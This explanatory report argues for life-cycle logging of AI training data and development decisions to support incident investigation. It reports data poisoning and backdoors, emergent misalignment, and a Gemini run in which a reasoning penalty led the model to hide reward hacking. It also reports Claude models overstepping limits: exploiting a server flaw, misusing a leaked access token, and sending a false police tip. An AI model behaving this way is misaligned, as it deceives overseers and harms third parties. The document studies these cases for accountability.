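# Logging standards across the AI life cycle: recording training data and development decisions for incident analysis

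## What an incident investigation needs and who holds it

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a scoring program rejecting people who should have received a loan. Investigators need records to find out why it happened. Some of these exist already, because engineers routinely log what a program does while it runs. But most of an AI model's behaviour comes from training, an automated process that adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. No programmer writes that behaviour, so there may be no faulty line of code to find. If the problem came from the examples, or from a choice about how to train or test the model, the evidence is in whatever the developer kept from months or years earlier.

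Life-cycle logging means keeping records from the first collection of data onwards. A standard for it would specify what developers must record at each stage and the terms on which investigators could use the records. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation to a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, Turri (2026) lists data updates, retraining and even the response to an earlier incident as points where things can go wrong. Turri also notes that underlying causes are hard to work out from what an observer can see.

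### What each stage leaves behind

The life cycle of a large model runs from data sourcing through training, evaluation and deployment to later updates. Most commercial developers publish little about data sourcing or training, so the records these stages leave are easiest to see in "fully open" projects, whose developers release nearly everything.

In data sourcing, a developer collects text, images or business records, removes duplicates, filters out unwanted material and decides how much of each source to use. This leaves the files, the filtering scripts and, if someone kept one, a list of where everything came from. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) releases all the training datasets for an open multimodal model, in reproducible versions and with their licences.

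Language models are usually trained in several stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six: pre-training on a large general corpus, a mid-training phase, an extension to longer documents, fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Its developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from every stage, along with the training settings, data mixtures, code and test protocols. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a more detailed release, with 386 saved training states, mostly 40 billion tokens apart (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the order of the training data, so anyone can regenerate the data used in any single training step. The developers could release this because the corpus's licence permits redistribution. A company that trains on private or licensed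 data could not publish the same files, but it could keep them.

Evaluation produces test questions, scores and a note of the test conditions. Someone then looks at the scores and decides whether to release the model. The reasons for that decision may survive only in chat messages and meeting notes.

In deployment, a log can record the input, output and time of each request. The model's behaviour also depends on things such as the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model, which the developer can change in an afternoon without retraining. Updates create new versions, each with its own history. With open models, some of that history takes place where the original developer can't see it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, follows the life cycle past release into reuse, where other people fine-tune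 the model for their own purposes.

### Three kinds of record

In an invented example, a software firm sells a tool that scores job applications, and a hospital group uses it to fill nursing posts. The tool keeps rejecting qualified nurses who took several years out of work. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the firm is the provider because it develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the hospital group is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

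A runtime log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, produced and did while running. An entry for one nurse might read: application received at 09:14 on 3 March, model version 4.2, score 31 out of 100, cut-off 50, rejection sent. With a few thousand such entries and the applications themselves, an investigator could establish that the tool marks down career gaps, but not how it came to do so.

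That explanation, if it exists anywhere, is in the development records, which the firm made before or between releases. These might include a data manifest, which lists each item in the training set with its source, fingerprint and processing. Here, an investigator would learn from it that the firm trained version 4.2 on the files of past hires, and that a cleaning script removed CVs with missing years as "incomplete". There might also be a decision record, a dated note of a choice and the evidence available at the time. This one would show that the team saw poor scores for returning nurses in a test and released the tool anyway.

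A third kind of record is published documentation, usually a model card, which is a short public description of a model, its uses and its test results. The firm might state in its card that the tool was trained on historical recruitment data in healthcare and that its decisions match those of human recruiters nine times in ten. Even if both statements were true, they would not help the nurse.

Existing disclosure criteria also fall short of what an investigator needs, because they serve a different purpose. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training from one release to the next, draws on criteria for whether a developer describes every stage of building a model, explains the objective of each, and releases code that lets outsiders train and run it. The released code does not have to match the code the developer used internally, which is the code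 an investigator needs. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires even less. A developer's transparency report must give the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full list, which does not include training data.

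### Which events count

How "incident" is defined partly determines whether anyone investigates. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out the most widely used definition and a family of related terms. The EU and California each define a narrower category of incidents that must be reported.

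| Term | Harm required | Systems covered | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights | Any AI system | Excluded, but included under a separate term, "AI hazard" |
| EU "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | For reporting: high-risk systems and, under a parallel duty, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Excluded |
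| California "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's parameters, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk | Models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train | One type only: a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

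The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the Act's definition of "serious incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) acknowledges that the Act does not define "incident" on its own. The draft interprets the fundamental-rights part of the "serious incident" definition to mean that only significant interference on a large scale is reportable, and gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender.

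The hospital's case could well count as an incident under the OECD definition. In the EU, it is probably a serious incident only if career gaps act as a proxy for sex, and proving that may require the records the investigation is trying to obtain. It falls far short of California's definition of "catastrophic," which requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage.

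A near miss is an event that could plausibly have become an incident but did not. If the hospital had spotted the pattern in a trial run, before any rejection went out, the training set would have had the same fault and only the outcome would have differed. Near misses are worth studying for this reason, and some definitions of an incident include them. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue, counts "near harm" events such as autonomous cars running red lights, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts a similar working definition. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, near misses do not trigger a report, but the report of a serious incident should include data on any that seem connected to it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems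 in AI Incident Governance*, point out that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

### Following a harm back to its causes

In root cause analysis, investigators start from the harm and keep asking what made each step possible. A qualified nurse got no interview because the hospital looked only at applicants above the cut-off. She fell below it because version 4.2 took points off for the gap in her CV. It did so because the cleaning script had removed almost everyone like her from the training set. Nobody stopped the release, because the people who had seen the test results had a delivery date to meet.

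Each of those answers needs different evidence. The runtime log records the cut-off and the score. To confirm that the gap was responsible, an investigator needs a saved copy of version 4.2 and has to run the application through it twice, with and without the gap. The script and the manifest explain the training set, and the decision record explains the release. Without the development records, the investigator can establish only that the model penalises career gaps. That is enough to justify switching the tool off, but not to determine whether the firm's other products were trained on the same files.

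The test at each link is counterfactual. The European Commission's draft guidance treats a malfunction as causal if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it, and accepts indirect causes. The test is fairly easy to apply to the last links in the chain. Applying it to earlier links is expensive, because someone would have to retrain the model to know for certain whether it would have treated the nurse fairly had the script kept those CVs. Investigators will often have to settle for a plausible mechanism and a record that fits it. The Commission does at least treat training data as evidence, since its draft lists overwriting training datasets among the alterations that can hinder a later technical investigation.

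Aviation investigators work with such chains, and one of their standard schemes runs from the unsafe act in the cockpit up to the habits of the organisation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the idea to AI systems that act on their own, and places training, development and design choices furthest from the incident. The EU *Code of Practice* also calls for a root cause analysis, but describes it in terms of the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. This description could include a cause in the training data, though it doesn't mention one.

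### Who holds the evidence

In the hospital case, and in most cases like it, the records lie with six parties.

- The provider has nearly all the development records: training files, saved versions, test results, internal notes. If the tool runs on its servers it has runtime logs as well, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs, subject to exceptions. A firm that built its tool on another company's general-purpose model may know little more about that model's training than the hospital does.
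- The deployer knows what it did with the scores, including who set the cut-off and whether any recruiter ever overrode it.
- The cloud host has records of machine use, storage and access. These can help to establish that a training job ran or that somebody deleted a file, but rarely what was in it.
- The user, here a recruiter at the hospital, has an account history and a memory of what the screen showed. Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers cannot always monitor the context users supply.
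- The injured party has a rejection email, and may not know that software was involved.
- The authority starts with what others send it. California's reporting form for critical safety incidents has to ask for a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether internal use of a model was involved. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

Signs that something has gone wrong are spread across this list. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But the provider holds nearly all the evidence of causes that predate deployment, and may also have the most to lose from releasing it.

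### Why public databases rarely contain causes

Outsiders who study AI failures mostly work from public catalogues. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Volunteers send AIID mainly news articles, while the OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news coverage.

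Before an event reaches either database, someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the source, make a record that survives and get it to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and find it within scope. The rejected nurse's case drops out at the second step. Mengesha and colleagues argue that most slow, diffuse harms do too, while sudden and dramatic ones get through.

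Reported incidents seldom come with technical detail. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), drawing on 4,743 reports. AIID's editors had begun collecting public responses from the companies involved, partly to fill in the technical gaps, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one, even counting bare acknowledgements. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for labelling technical causes that covered 188 of more than 750 incidents at the time. Each label is marked "known" or "potential" because the underlying reports are incomplete. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and the editors could not tell when the faulty components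 had entered the process.

After an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian for the first time, a researcher identified 24 distinct sources of risk, organisational as well as technical. Richards and colleagues say this was possible because transport regulators had published investigation reports, which most AI incidents lack. Even without such reports, they find the database useful for studying how companies and lawmakers react to harm, and Mengesha and colleagues use such databases to set a lower bound on how much harm occurs.

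### The case for life-cycle logging

The argument for making developers keep records throughout the life cycle rests on four premises.

1. Many incidents have causes that were already in place before anyone deployed the system.
2. Investigators often cannot recover those causes later unless somebody recorded them at the time.
3. A limited set of records would be enough to recover them, so developers need not keep everything.
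4. Keeping a record is separate from owning it and from having the right to read it, so a law can require a provider to keep records while they remain the provider's property and closed to general inspection.

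## Incidents that begin in the training data

Training data is the earliest stage of the life cycle, and a good place to start testing the first two premises. A model learns the regularities in its training examples, including ones that nobody noticed or wanted. Many of these affect the output only for certain inputs. If the developer's tests include no such input, the developer releases the model with the fault and someone else finds it.

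### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a text caption. The nonprofit LAION published it for research, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly used software that computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with databases of known abuse images, so they didn't have to view the images. A Canadian child protection centre confirmed the matches where possible. The report counted 1,008 links, or 0.000017% of the index. Outsiders could run this check only because the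 index was public.

LAION (2024) reports that it learned of the findings from the press a day before publication and withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. Over the following months it compared the index with about 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead by then. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for possibly exposing children's private information. It released a cleaned version in August 2024. The comparison was possible because LAION had computed fingerprints of its images in March 2023 to stop anyone from slipping false images into the dataset. Without them, LAION would have had to download the images again and could not have checked any that had since gone offline.

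Withdrawing the dataset did not affect models that developers had already trained on it. The Stanford report advised retiring those models where feasible, and PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that the company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The images' effect on what the models could produce is less certain. The Stanford group thought the images were "likely" contributing to harmful outputs (Fortune, 2023), but measuring their contribution would require training a model without them. 404 Media found messages on LAION's public chat server showing that its leaders knew such material might be in their datasets. Outsiders might never have learned this if the leaders had used a private channel.

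A company with private training data can run the same check itself, and Amazon does. It told US senator Chuck Grassley that in 2025 it detected 1,098,047 instances of possible abuse material, removed them before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The total is hard to interpret because companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that child safety officials complained that Amazon had not said where the material came from, which could keep police from finding perpetrators and protecting victims. Amazon replied that it could give no further details, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI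 training data*. The missing record is simply the address and retrieval date of each item, stored next to its fingerprint.

### Data that leaves people out

Some faults are caused by data missing from the training set, so searching the set for bad items will not find them. In the invented hospital case, the fault came from CVs that a cleaning script had removed, which a list of the final training files would not include. To find the cause, an investigator would need a log of what each processing step removed, with counts before and after the step for each relevant group (here, applicants with and without career gaps).

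Ezell and colleagues list unrepresentative, false, private and deliberately corrupted data among the causes of incidents. They recommend that developers keep a change log for every new model version, covering the data, human feedback and learning methods behind the update. An investigator could then compare the last version without a fault with the first version that has it. They give the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. Editors of the AI Incident Database, working from public information rather than such records, attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", a label that would fit many different mistakes. The data doesn't include the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers, but Ezell and colleagues suggest that fuller records could show whether those instructions were at fault.

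### Poisoned documents

Someone who wants to sabotage a model can plant documents where its developer is likely to collect training data. The aim is often to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase that the attacker chose. Ordinary tests rarely include the phrase, so they tend to miss the backdoor.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would have protected large models because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and proportionally more text for larger models. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after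 a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

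The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models, and gibberish is a mild harm. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. How quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had spread the poisoned examples through the training. But the main finding still changes what a useful record looks like, because a summary of the training data by source and size can't expose 250 poisoned documents. A spot check probably wouldn't either, since a random 1% sample would contain two or three of them, and a reviewer who didn't know the trigger could mistake them for ordinary web junk.

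An item-by-item manifest is more useful, at least after somebody has noticed the trigger. An investigator could search the stored text for the phrase, then look up where and when the developer collected each match. The developer has to record each document's fingerprint at the time of collection, because whoever planted the text can later change the page back. A record of the order in which the model trained on the data would also help, since a long stretch of clean data could explain why one version shows the backdoor strongly and the next hardly at all.

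### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples to teach it one task, but this can also change its behavior far beyond that task. Betley and colleagues found an instance of this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The training examples were answers containing insecure code, given to prompts that did not request it. After fine-tuning, the models gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code when the prompts presented it as educational.

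That last control showed that the same kind of code could do damage or not, depending on the prompt that came before it. If a developer kept only the answers, or recorded only that the set contained "coding examples", an investigator could not tell the dangerous dataset from the harmless one.

Training on bad advice can make a model misaligned, as training on bad code can. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 general questions, and another model graded about 45% of the answers as misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, fewer than 300, produced roughly the same rate. Qwen and Llama models also became misaligned when trained on the same data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026)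 found that the problem is broad but uneven across test questions, so a developer who tries only a handful before release could easily miss it.

A standard safety classifier flagged all of Paulo and colleagues' examples of wrong advice as unsafe, but other damaging data looks harmless. Reddy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers selected 100 harmless-looking fine-tuning examples, many of them lists and maths questions. After training on these, attempts to get past the model's safeguards succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Because reading such data would not reveal the problem, investigators need the complete fine-tuning set, including prompts, and saved copies of the model from just before and just after fine-tuning. By testing both copies, they could at least establish that the fault arose during fine-tuning.

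### Data that another model wrote

Many developers train one model, the "student", on the output of another, the "teacher". This method, called distillation, is a cheap way to pass on a skill, but it can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the output. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers use a system prompt to give the teacher a trait, such as an obsession with cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune the student on the remaining replies, without the system prompt. In some cases, the student names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

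In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred less trivial traits than an affection for cats. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on lists of numbers the teacher generated. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the state of the board. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, a richer signal than the numbers alone. Plain text was enough to transfer a simpler skill. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%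 after it was trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions.

A content check would have passed all of these files. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that filtering data by its meaning may not control what a student model inherits.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Cloud and colleagues had found that the teacher and student had to come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer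 between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found exceptions to both limits. They produced the effect while training all the parameters of a small model and found traces of it between models that had little in common. The table gives their results for students that learned from number lists.

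| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median effect in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The "effect" is the rise in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. Transfer between unrelated models seems to be real but so weak that a few trials could easily miss it, which would reconcile most of these findings. The effect is strong, and most worrying in practice, when a developer trains a model on output from a closely related model. Developers have good reason to do this, for instance when they use one version of a model to write training data for the next.

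So the record has to identify the exact version of the model that wrote the data, as well as what the data contains. In the cat experiment, the trait came from the teacher's system prompt, and anyone who later tested the same model without that prompt would find nothing unusual. The record therefore also needs the prompt and any other modification to the model. If the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, the record should include that fact, since the saved text would be only part of what the student received.

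Testing the teacher's behaviour is not enough to predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that described an animal preference, then trained new ones after moving the key statements from the end of each document to the start. The new teachers were about as biased as the old ones but passed on much less of the bias. They conclude that one has to examine the teacher's own training data. This means following the teacher's lineage, the chain that links a model version to the datasets, earlier models and processing steps it came from. A developer can do this for data it generated itself, but often can't for text from the open web, because nobody knows which pages were written by a model or which model wrote them.

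### Recovering training data from a finished model

Developers need to keep records of training data partly because investigators cannot reliably work backwards from a finished model to the data. Text is easiest to trace when a model repeats it word for word. Ezell and colleagues mention that the *New York Times* got one of OpenAI's GPT models to reproduce many of its articles. Long verbatim passages are strong evidence that a text was in the training data, but a model memorises only some of that data.

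For everything else, investigators can use membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in the training set, often from how well the model predicts it. Researchers rate these methods by AUC, the probability that a method scores a random text from the training set above a random text from outside it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest methods under favorable conditions, training over 4,000 reference models on known subsets of the data to see how a model's predictions differ between texts it has and hasn't trained on. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC still stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553. It reached 0.744 for a smaller model that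 trained on each text twice. An outside investigator could hardly repeat this on a commercial model, because it requires training many similar models on similar data.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. The best method had an average AUC of 0.68. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off at 32 billion. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other material. Other differences between the texts inside and outside the training set, such as their date, shifted the AUC of some methods by as much as 0.42. At an AUC of 0.68, a method ranks a text from outside the training set above one from inside it about one time in three. That would be poor evidence that a particular poisoned document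 was in the training set, and the investigator would need a copy of the document before starting.

Other tools start from the output. OLMoTrace finds passages in a model's response that also occur verbatim in the training data. Its index sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow, so a search works like looking up a word in a dictionary. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds, which makes it practical to search even a very large training set, provided that the developer has kept it. They warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The search also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that after someone renames the variables in code, OLMoTrace tends to lose the true source of passages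 longer than 15 tokens. It would not help with emergent misalignment, because the insecure code and the malicious advice have no wording in common.

Data attribution can link a harmful output to training examples. It calculates how training on each example would change the model's parameters, then looks for examples that change them in the same direction as training on the harmful output would. Reddy and colleagues tested whether this method scored insecure code higher than matching secure code in models with emergent misalignment. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. The method processed a fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. Pre-training sets are thousands of times larger, and Liu and colleagues call an older, more exact form of attribution intractable at that scale.

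Attribution scores are estimates, and Paulo and colleagues checked theirs by retraining. When they removed the 20% of bad-advice examples that scored highest, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 45% to about 40%. When they removed the lowest-scoring 20%, it rose to almost 55%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it. The scores therefore pick out examples that matter more, but no small group of examples caused the misalignment. The most influential examples also differed from one model to another, so an investigator who ran the analysis on a similar public model could identify the wrong ones.

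For subliminal learning, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identifies a trait a student model has picked up from its teacher, without anyone having to guess the trait beforehand. The tests cover only one 7-billion-parameter model, and the method assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, which is not true of a backdoor.

Tracing and attribution therefore make records more valuable, because they let an investigator search an archive too large for anyone to read. Both need the actual training data, and attribution also needs the right version of the model. A court may be able to order a developer to open its training data for inspection, but only if the developer still has it.

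## Incidents that begin in a development decision

Developers choose what to reward during training, which changes to combine in an update, what to test for and when to release. Any of these choices can cause a model to fail, even if every item in its training data is harmless. A data manifest would not record these decisions, so a developer could keep every training file and still be unable to explain some failures.

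Choices about rewards are the least familiar, so an invented example may help. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The score is often a weighted sum of several signals, such as whether the reply is correct and whether users like it. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. On the developer's main signal, an honest reply scores 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4. The developer tries two new signals based on users' reactions, each with 20% of the total weight. Both give the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

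| Signals in use | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Main signal and one new signal | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Main signal and both new signals | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The honest reply still scores higher when either new signal is added alone, but adding both makes training push the model towards flattery. A team that tested each signal separately and recorded only "pass" would have had no warning. If it had kept the scores, it could have seen that a single new signal cut the honest reply's lead from 0.30 to 0.14.

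### The GPT-4o update

Something like this may have happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update made it sycophantic, so it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT the previous May. For each update, the company typically tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened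 its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the standard test results generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users seemed to go well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but none of the required pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model based on the favourable test and trial results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

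The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown the problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Detection was quick partly because so many people could notice the fault; OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI does not describe harm to any particular person, so on its account alone the episode may have been a near miss.

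The saved earlier version gave more balanced replies, so the fault must have come from something in the update. OpenAI is much less sure which part of the update was responsible. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, quotes its first explanation, from 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that account "relatively thin" and compared the fuller one of 2 May to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). The fuller account is also more hedged, giving OpenAI's "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part".

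To find out more, an investigator would need the separately adjusted models that OpenAI had tested before combining them. A new sycophancy test on each would show whether any one change was enough to cause the problem. If none was, someone would have to train new combinations. Three changes give eight possible combinations and ten give 1,024, though leaving out one of the ten at a time would take only ten training runs. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the separate models or tried any of this.

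### The penalty on Gemini's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of cheating. A common form of cheating in training is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

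Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage cheating, but a model can also avoid such a penalty by leaving its cheating out of the reasoning.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Openly discussed shortcuts would then have fallen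 only from about 89 to 80, so the drop in vocabulary greatly overstates the improvement.

Nobody had weighed the risks of this penalty beforehand, because nobody had meant to apply it to the reasoning. Google worked out the effect by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions throughout an existing training run. If it had kept only the finished model, it could have measured the final rate of silent shortcuts but not how much that rate had risen during training. In a second, comparable run, the scoring system had no access to the reasoning, and the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the rise, but the first run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect might be different in a commercial one.

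*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Whether a developer does so also affects what can be inferred from runtime logs. Suppose a coding tool deletes a customer's files, and its logged reasoning contains no hint of a shortcut. That absence is some evidence that the model did not knowingly take one if the developer never penalised the reasoning, but otherwise the model may have learned in training not to mention it. To tell which, an investigator would need a record of what the scoring system had access to during training, which the runtime log does not provide.

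Cheng makes a related point about an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to have an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. Records of the original tests could not have included the result, but a developer that keeps the model can run the new benchmark on it.

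### Claude's actions on real websites

Some incidents happen during development. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while carrying out an automated test. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers the false homicide tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police and other cases in which it took unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating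 accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic's decisions to run the test on the live internet and to rely on an incomplete list of prohibited actions made the tip possible.

In other cases, the model got round an obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server to run commands on it. Claude Mythos 5 used an access token taken from a state agency's public dashboard to search one of the agency's paid databases for free. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

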